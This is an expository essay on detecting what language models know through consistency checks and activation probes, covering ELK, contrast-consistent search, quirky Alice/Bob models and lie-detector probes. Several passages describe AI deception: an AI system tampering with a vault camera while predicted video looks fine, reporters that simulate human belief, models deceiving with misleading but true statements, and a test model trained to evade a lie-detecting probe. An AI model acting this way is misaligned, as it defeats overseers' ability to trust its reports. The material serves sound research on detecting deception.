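The best reply to the main objection is that disagreement still exposes many invented answers, especially when the observer asks more than one model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, took two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did.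 On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding this comparison raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Tan and colleagues also found little overlap between models. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Models agreed most of the time on the imaginary quiz, but each quiz question offered four choices and some clues. Tan and colleagues asked open questions, which allow many different mistakes, and the larger Llama presumably knew some of the answers. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens if the models share training data, which Zhou and colleagues suspect most current models do.

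### Stronger checks than repetition

An observer can ask separate questions whose answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose the historian character gives a general's year of birth, year of death and age at death, each in a fresh conversation. Any two of these nearly determine the third. If the network were picking the age at random from ten values, the age would match the two years at most one time in five, and each further linked question would make a chance match less likely. (Some probes of activations use a similar constraint, that a statement and its negation can't both be true.) Consistent answers make invention on the spot less likely, but they don't rule out a stored fiction, since the facts of Sherlock Holmes's life are also fairly consistent.

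It also helps to ask several different questions about a claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They split the text into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers measured how much the answers agreed with each other and with the claim. Low agreement predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

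Invented control items, such as the made-up products and athletes in earlier studies, show how often a model gives the same answer repeatedly when there is nothing to know. *PhantomBench* (2026) creates such items by recombining words and word fragments from real terms, then removes any result that appears in a very large collection of web text. Suppose the historian character gives the same year ten times for 80% of well-documented battles. If it also does so for 60% of invented battles, the likelihood ratio for this consistency is only 1.3. If it does so for 5%, the ratio is 16.

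The control items must be unknown to the model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates newly made-up items from fictional ones, because cities and medicines from novels and games have probably appeared in training text. A model that answers consistently about a fictional city may know the novel it comes from.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used all three kinds: 50 real items, 49 fictional ones and 47 made-up ones, such as the "Dornwick Plateau". It left out items whose reality the model misjudged, most of which were made up. That is reasonable for a study of how training changes beliefs, but it would be a mistake when measuring a guessing baseline, because a model is most likely to invent confident, repeatable answers about made-up names it takes for real.

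None of these checks will catch a false fact that the network has stored and reports consistently, so the observer also needs an outside record. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single claims and checking each against search results, databases or other sources. The observer must still estimate how often a model would match the record by guessing. In the imaginary quiz, the models matched most of the marked answers even though they had no way of knowing them.

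## Answers a model encodes but does not give

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall many facts that their weights contain. Developers sometimes train an assistant to deny a fact, but these models were answering ordinary questions about Wikipedia articles, and no prompt told them to withhold anything. Researchers have looked for such missing answers in a model's activations and in the probabilities of answers it didn't give.

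### Scoring every candidate answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a question by ranking. They collect many plausible answers, score each one using information from the model, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Knowledge of the question is then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and it averages one half if the scores are random. A question can have several correct answers, such as "Vienna" and "Wien".

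An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if its average K over many questions is clearly higher under an internal score than under any external score.

Suppose the question is where an obscure composer was born, and the answer is Vienna. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
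|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | No | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Vienna | Yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Prague | No | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Linz | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wien | Yes | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. Probability ranks Vienna above Prague and Linz, and Wien above none of the wrong answers, so K is 2/6, or 33%. The model would usually tell a user "Graz", which has the highest probability. The probe's score ranks Vienna above all three wrong answers and Wien above Graz and Linz, so K is 5/6, or 83%. The difference of 50 points would be hidden knowledge if no other external score did better.

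### Right answers that never came up

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a work's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model graded the answers. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it to the set of candidate answers.

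They tried three external scores. Two used the model's probability of writing the answer. For the third, they showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability that it would reply "correct". The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question and answer together.

The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40% of the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

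For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one, though the model had never produced it in those 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from that many attempts only about 5% of the time, so these answers probably had lower probabilities than that. Repeated questioning brought out many facts that censored assistants had omitted, but it would be an impractical way to find these answers.

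The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When asked about the bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge the candidates, Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47% chance of being correct, so it was useful for comparing answers but not for deciding whether any one was true.

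The models were better at judging answers than at producing them, since the third external score beat the other two in every test. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference in much larger models. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it encoded when a question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others for most models. Errors on obscure facts were also mostly failures of recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63% of those.

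### A model that always says yes

A wrong answer can also have a much simpler cause. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion was valid in half of the 1,200 trials. In the other half, the researchers had made it invalid with a single change of meaning.

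The model answered "yes" every time, which made its answers worthless as evidence.

A linear probe on the model's activations judged 89.8% of the same trials correctly, and its AUROC for ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones was 0.964. The problems used 30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas. The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30, so the probe could not succeed by memorising a structure.

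Much of this information was also available without a probe. Before the model outputs an answer, it computes a score for every possible next token. The margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the model outputs "yes" if the margin is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, so the model output "yes" every time, but the margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). Moving the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the margins back towards zero.

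No role seems to explain the constant "yes". The base version of the model, which had no post-training, also said "yes" almost every time.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. In their own task, the probe's advantage over the margin was only 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter model. But a misplaced cutoff can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Expressed as a percentage, the probe's advantage for the smallest model is about 9%. That is not far from Llama's 14% on factual questions, but it is well short of Gemma's 57%. (The comparison is loose because K compares answers to the same question and AUROC compares answers to different ones.)

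A better prompt might narrow Gemma's gap. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to exceed every possible external score, but the study tested only three. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, a model may be able to state facts that seem accessible only through its activations. Reasoning before answering helped their models recall encoded facts, but it helped far less with facts the models had not encoded.

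### Stated beliefs and internal readings in games

Games provide another test, because the experimenter knows everything that a player has to infer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three kinds of game. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose between A and B, and a table shows how many points each combination earns them. The others were Chameleon, the party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word, and a 20-card version of poker.

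The researchers trained linear probes to read a hidden fact from the activations at the moment the model chose its move. They also asked the model about the same fact directly. The internal readings were more accurate in four of five settings:

| Hidden fact | More accurate |
|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays A or B | Probe |
| The game's equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone | Probe |
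| An opponent's poker card | Probe |
| Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The secret word in Chameleon | Stated belief |

Sobotka and colleagues could not train an ordinary linear probe to choose among the possible secret words, because the words change from game to game. Instead, they measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's own representation of each candidate word, which requires no training. They attribute the exception to this weaker method.

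That is plausible, but the exception also raises a doubt about the other four results. For the simple games, the probes were trained on thousands of examples labeled with the right answers, while the model stated its belief without any such training. The stated belief did better only in the one setting where the probe had no such training either. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning what typical games look like.

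The models also played worse than their beliefs allowed. In about 95% of the simple games, choosing the best move according to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own play. The models would also have played better by acting on their stated beliefs. This was partly because they were biased towards moves labelled "A". Llama often chose A with a probability above 90% when it was the best move, but was much less reliable when the best move was B.

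Newer models have less of this problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, generally stated more accurate beliefs. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its stated belief would have improved the result in only 8.5% of games with two possible moves, but in 28.1% of games with three.

### Whether the probe does the work itself

A probe is itself trained, so it may score well without detecting an answer the network has computed. It could compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations, or it could learn a superficial cue, such as that sentences containing "not" are usually false. All three studies tried to rule this out, with varying success.

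Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and gave the model only the candidate conclusion. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen, so a probe that measured only logical validity should drop to an AUROC of 0.5. The probe still reached 0.817. It reached 0.828 with premises from a different problem, compared with 0.962 with the right premises. The mismatched premises keep the prompt in its usual form, so missing text alone can't explain the drop from 0.962.

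About two-thirds of the probe's advantage over chance was therefore available from the conclusion alone. Most of the spoiled conclusions were reversed statements, which often sound odd. On one set of negated conclusions, the probe scored 0.933 without any premises.

The remaining third looks like the network really checking the conclusion against the premises. Some spoiled conclusions only swapped who did what to whom, as in "Anna supervises Ben" and "Ben supervises Anna", which sound equally natural. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. Still, the headline figure of 89.8% overstates how well the network does this checking.

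A second task removed such cues. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model is asked whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5. For short paths, the full probe scored 0.704 and the margin scored 0.587. For longer paths, the full probe scored only 0.581, so there was little hidden information to find.

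Cues are an even bigger problem when models write answers freely. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, predictions based on ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe.

Gekhman and colleagues used short answers, which leave less room for cues of this kind. They chose facts that are hard to guess and used separate questions for training and testing. They took the wrong answers from the model's own attempts, so the probe could not score well just by rejecting absurd ones. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer. Otherwise, it might have learned to detect whether the model could answer a question instead of which answer was right.

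The probe could have learned simply to prefer likely answers, because in training the correct answers were the model's most likely ones and the wrong answers came from more random sampling. That shortcut would have hurt the probe by placing the reference answers the model never produced near the bottom of its ranking.

A probe could also use other shortcuts, such as learning that large record labels are often the right answer, or that a manufacturer's name tends to share a word with the product's. A shared word would be enough to rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" for the Volvo B58. It is less likely to help with authors, whose names seldom appear in their titles, but the gap appeared for authors too. Scoring the candidates without the question, as Villuri and colleagues did with their conclusions, would show how much these shortcuts contribute.

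Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor directly on the information in the game prompts, such as past moves and payoffs, and compared it with the probe for Llama. It was almost as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each move. Estimating this takes little more than counting, so the result reveals little about what the network had inferred. No linear formula can produce the equilibrium from the payoffs, and the second predictor did no better than chance at predicting it, while the probe did much better. The network must have done some of the calculation, although the probe might have combined partial results into the answer.

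They also measured how easily a probe could learn to identify which of two types of opponent the model faced. Activations from later layers gave the probe a clear advantage over guessing, but those from early layers gave none. If the probe were inferring the opponent's type from the raw prompt entirely by itself, it should have done better with the early layers.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends several checks that require few resources. Researchers can shuffle the labels, since a probe that still scores well must be picking up something other than the intended property. They can also plant a known signal in the data and confirm that the probe detects it. The second check matters most when a probe finds nothing. Some of the paper's own probes failed to train properly, and it warns against treating such failures as evidence that the network lacks the information.

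### Information the network does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Herrmann and Levinstein would not call it a belief on that basis, because they require a representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model.

Networks seem to carry information that they do not use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of trials where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

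In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested how much of the information a truth probe uses also affects the model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into components. Only 12 of the 100 components that mattered most to the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing components that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing components that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

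The opposite can happen too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found parts of an image model that strongly affected its object count, even though probes could read little about the count from them. In one version of the simple game, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best move 94% of the time, although the probe could barely identify the opponent's type. The model may have worked directly from the past moves and the payoffs.

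There is a good argument for counting encoded information as knowledge only if the model uses it. Activations preserve much of the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could work out almost anything that follows from it, including the solution to a logic problem the model never attempted. If everything a probe could extract counted as knowledge, a model would know almost every consequence of whatever it had just read. Using only linear probes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

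The argument is weaker for facts that the prompt doesn't contain, such as a book's author. If a properly controlled probe can identify the author, the information must come from the weights, and it fits the definition of encoded knowledge whether or not the model uses it. It is also hard to show that a model never uses a fact. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, seemed not to use its own verdicts until it was given four worked examples.

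A fact that only a probe can find is a poor guide to what a model will say or do. The most interesting test cases are the answers that Gemma, Llama and Mistral never gave in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked them first. If the models gave these answers when the question was reworded or when they reasoned first, the facts would count as known by nearly any standard. Otherwise, the probe would be the only evidence for calling them knowledge.

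## Alice and Bob: test models with two sets of answers

The probe that ranked answers Gemma never gave was trained on questions whose answers people already knew. On such questions, what the network has stored usually matches what a well-informed person would say, so a probe could learn to track either. The difference shows only on questions that people get wrong or can't answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with a story about a diamond in a vault.

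### The diamond and the camera

An AI system protects the diamond by operating the vault's machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look fine, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly.

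Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply training answers only for scenes they fully understand. A reporter could get all of these right either by putting the predictor's information into words or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from a contest for solutions, calls the first, honest method "direct translation" and the second the "human simulator". The two methods give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those scenes.

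One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without revealing anything.

These counterexamples show that honest reporting is not guaranteed, but they do not show that it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues rejected any training method that failed in one plausible imagined case. They also thought it plausible that a reporter would learn direct translation, since the predictor has already worked out most of what the reporter needs.

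### A search for consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without using human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", wrote it once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", and recorded the network's activations for each version. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then turned each version's activations into a number between 0 and 1, written p(x⁺) for "Yes" and p(x⁻) for "No". Training adjusted the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

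loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket measures consistency and is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could do that by always giving 0.5, so the other term penalises indecision and is zero only if at least one of the numbers is zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
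| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. The method can therefore sort answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias towards one of the two options. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

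Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that UnifiedQA still represented the right answer when it wrote the wrong one. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered its accuracy. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively deceiving anyone.

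### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring the loss to zero by following any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, whether or not h matches the true answers. If the probe gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version, the two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero.

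The rule could be "1 if Alice would answer yes". A rule based on anyone's opinions satisfies the loss as well as one based on the truth, however wrong the opinions are, as long as that person rejects the opposite of each opinion they hold. The proof shows only that such a rule exists. A linear probe might not be able to express it, or training might not find it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training actually finds, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In each prompt, they described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and randomly assigned her the opinion that the review was positive or negative. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review itself was positive. In another test, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. Many probes detected which word had been added, and accuracy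 on the reviews fell to 50%.

The probes may have succeeded without detecting Alice's opinion as an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could succeed by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. The network could also reasonably predict from the prompt that the next speaker would agree with Alice.

In a subtler version without the repeated word, Alice sorts short texts by topic and always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. She has not yet said anything about the text in question. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. Simpler methods that also used no labels were mostly accurate here, and a probe trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments. The activations apparently contained enough information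 to find the right answer, but searching for consistency often found something else.

Farquhar and colleagues expect a network to contain many features that behave like truth, because tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps it predict text. That seems likely for networks that can write as so many characters, and it would make it hard for researchers to list all such features and pick the right one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method for cases where another feature is more prominent than knowledge. Removing prominent distractions should help with "Banana", but whether it would help with an opinion that has the same structure as knowledge is less clear.

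### Bob's arithmetic

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which the speaker's answer can differ from the right answer. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. They trained one "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks, 96 in total.

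| Task | Alice says yes if | Bob says yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | the sum is correct | the result is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | the city is north of the equator | the city is east of Greenwich |
| Authorship | the person wrote the book | the person has the author's first name |

Alice accepts 12 + 34 = 46, for example, while Bob rejects it and accepts 12 + 34 = 56.

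Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on prompts that named Alice. On these prompts the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe could learn to read either. They then applied the probes to prompts that named Bob, where the output and the correct answer often differ.

In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer when the model wrote Bob's wrong one. Early layers carried little information. In later layers the results were less predictable, and some probes gave Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, by taking the earliest one where a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's.

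They measured success as the share of the gap between Bob and Alice that a probe closed:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − Bob's AUROC) / (Alice's AUROC − Bob's AUROC)

The best method recovered 89%. A harder test used Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing, because people checking a capable model may be able to label only easy cases. On this test, the best method recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice.

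The 75% is an average over very different tasks. The same method recovered 92% for hemispheres and 81% for addition, but only 40% for science questions. For authors and capital cities, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the gap was too small to give a meaningful percentage. Contrast-consistent search, whose main attraction was that it needed no labels, recovered 54% after training on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's.

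In the addition task, Bob's rule changes a digit of the correct sum, so the network needs that sum to produce his answer. It is unsurprising, then, that a probe could find the correct sum. In the hemispheres task, Bob's answer depends on longitude and the correct answer depends on latitude. The network seems to have represented the correct answer even though it didn't need it for the reply.

The correct answer may have been easier to recover because most of the quirky models came from light training that makes only limited changes to the weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best method's score on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (without the largest model), so more thorough training might hide the correct answer better.

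In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also failed to follow the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts. This suggests that the network represents something like Bob's answer even while it writes as Alice. If so, what a probe detects depends on whose answers served as its training labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded how probe readings normally varied across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It worked less well on tasks where Alice and Bob gave similar answers, so it was probably detecting more than Bob's name.

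None of this rules out the human simulator. A well-informed person would agree with Alice on these questions, so a probe that tracked such a person's beliefs would pass every test. The experiment separates truth from what the current speaker says, but not from what people believe. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not use questions that human experts can't answer, because nobody could have graded the answers.

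### Probes for newer models

The largest quirky model had 12 billion parameters, and a single name triggered its errors. Mallen's probes stayed within one task while the speaker changed. Cooney and colleagues instead trained one of their probes on lies about which country a city is in, then tested it on false denials about the model's own behaviour. Their detectors did much worse on trained secrets than on prompted lies.

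Some of the lost accuracy came from a badly placed threshold. For another probe, balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Across 31 models, the largest with a trillion parameters, prompted lies were generally easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues think such detectors could contribute to a wider audit, but could not support a claim like "this model does not believe it has this goal" with 95% confidence.

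*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) used characters to build the probe itself. Llama 3.2 3B played eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker and a whistleblower. Each character answered ten questions about situations where someone might leave out an awkward fact. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which these averages varied most. The main direction cleanly separated honest from deceptive characters, and the ordinary assistant lay close to the honest ones.

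The persona coordinates of a new reply are its positions along these directions. Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on the top three coordinates instead of all the activations. They used five datasets on deception and five on sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the new probes did better than ordinary probes for most pairs of datasets. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred badly, and results got worse for a few pairs where ordinary probes had already worked well. They tested only two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

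These coordinates indicate what kind of character is speaking, not what the network knows. They might flag a spin doctor's reply, but they would not reveal the fact it left out. An honest character with mistaken beliefs, such as Aristotle, would presumably have coordinates much like the fact-checker's.

Probes for false statements can also miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumptions behind existing truth probes and propose one that sorts statements into more than two classes.

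A developer could also train a model to defeat a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a test model that evades the paper's method of reading withheld knowledge. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks.

### Whether a probe reads beliefs

Even a probe that gave the right answer every time might not be reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

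They also argue that labeled data makes it hard to separate truth from similar properties. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can confidently label true or false, and for those statements, truth almost coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed, being easy to verify online, or being believed by a particular person. If researchers remove one of these correlations from the training data, others remain. Requiring the probe's probabilities to be consistent doesn't help, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is false or not commonly believed.

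They also trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters, using true and false sentences that nearly all lacked negation. The probes classified 81 to 83% of new scientific statements correctly, but only 37 to 41% of similar statements containing "not", which is worse than guessing. Adding negated sentences about companies and the original scientific statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements to between 53 and 60%.

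Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the problem was in the model. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Better than chance is a low standard, but the trend supports their explanation. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the distinction between true and false statements themselves.

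This answers the experimental objection better than the conceptual one. A probe that tracks common belief would handle negation just as well, because people who believe that the Earth orbits the Sun also reject the statement that it doesn't. Such a probe could still be evidence that the network encodes knowledge, since a network can't represent what astronomers believe without having that information. But it would mislead an observer where astronomers are wrong, or where the network has information they lack, as the predictor in the vault does.

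Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth could help a network predict text, and that experiments will have to settle whether it does so. The standards they later proposed (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use) are partly an answer to their own objection. No single standard is enough, but each rules out some false candidates. The uncle's reversed advice fails on use, and a probe that works only on unnegated sentences fails on uniformity.

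In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that even all four would be enough. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Like a belief, an accepted claim can guide behaviour, fit with other claims and appear across topics. On their account, belief differs from acceptance because it responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change. They think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, so researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the model does.

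## A model playing Darwin denies knowing about DNA

Sturgeon and colleagues simulated Charles Darwin with a system prompt that sets the scene in Victorian England in about 1882 and lists DNA among the things he does not know. His denial that he knows about DNA is therefore almost worthless as evidence of what the network knows.

The character's assertions are harder to interpret than its denials. Darwin will say that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, which scientists of his day accepted and later physicists abandoned. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the network cannot have lost its modern physics. But its activations might represent the aether as real while it writes as Darwin, and further training might change what the weights encode.

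### Falsehoods that Darwin would have believed

The experiment used 15 characters. Ten are historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Ada Lovelace, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Renaissance adviser and a radio engineer of the 1930s, whose views depend less on the details of one person's life. For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds, half about the character's own field and half about general beliefs of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

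| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between falsehoods Darwin would have believed, such as the existence of the aether, and falsehoods on similar topics that he would not have believed, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. If the network begins to treat only the first kind as true, the change follows Darwin's opinions. If the readings for both kinds rise equally, the prompt or the training has probably made the network treat falsehoods in general as more true.

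### A scale from false to true

The researchers trained the truth probe on simple true and false sentences from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which found that large models represent truth roughly along a single direction. To score a new statement, they put it in the user's turn of a chat, so the model read the claim rather than made it. The results were similar when they put the statement in the model's own turn.

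The researchers rescaled the raw scores to average 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The lift is the calibrated score after an intervention minus the score before it. Training can rotate the truth direction, so the researchers trained a new probe for each model whose weights had changed.

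The readings come from layers 30 and 56 of Llama 3.3 70B. The probe was trained on plain text, but at layer 56 it still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92. At layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance in that format. The layer 56 readings therefore deserve more trust, but several of the published figures come from layer 30.

### From a prompt to a trained character

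The least invasive ways of creating a character did not change the model's weights. One was to use the system prompt, and another was to begin the conversation with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without giving the name. With 32 of them, Llama took on the right identity in about half of its replies. The rate was 80 to 100% for some famous people and zero for some obscure ones.

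The researchers also fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 300 answers as each character to questions such as "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" (Darwin recalls the damp vegetation of Brazil). Another model rated how well each character's views suited the role. The average rating was 86.8 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 59.0 with a system prompt alone.

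Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) described the most thorough method in *Open Character Training*. It starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A teacher model answers many questions while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same questions without it. Training then makes the teacher's answers more likely and the model's own less likely. Next, the model writes descriptions of its own character and holds conversations with itself, and it trains on these texts too, using 12,000 per character. Maiya and colleagues found that the trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than prompted ones did.

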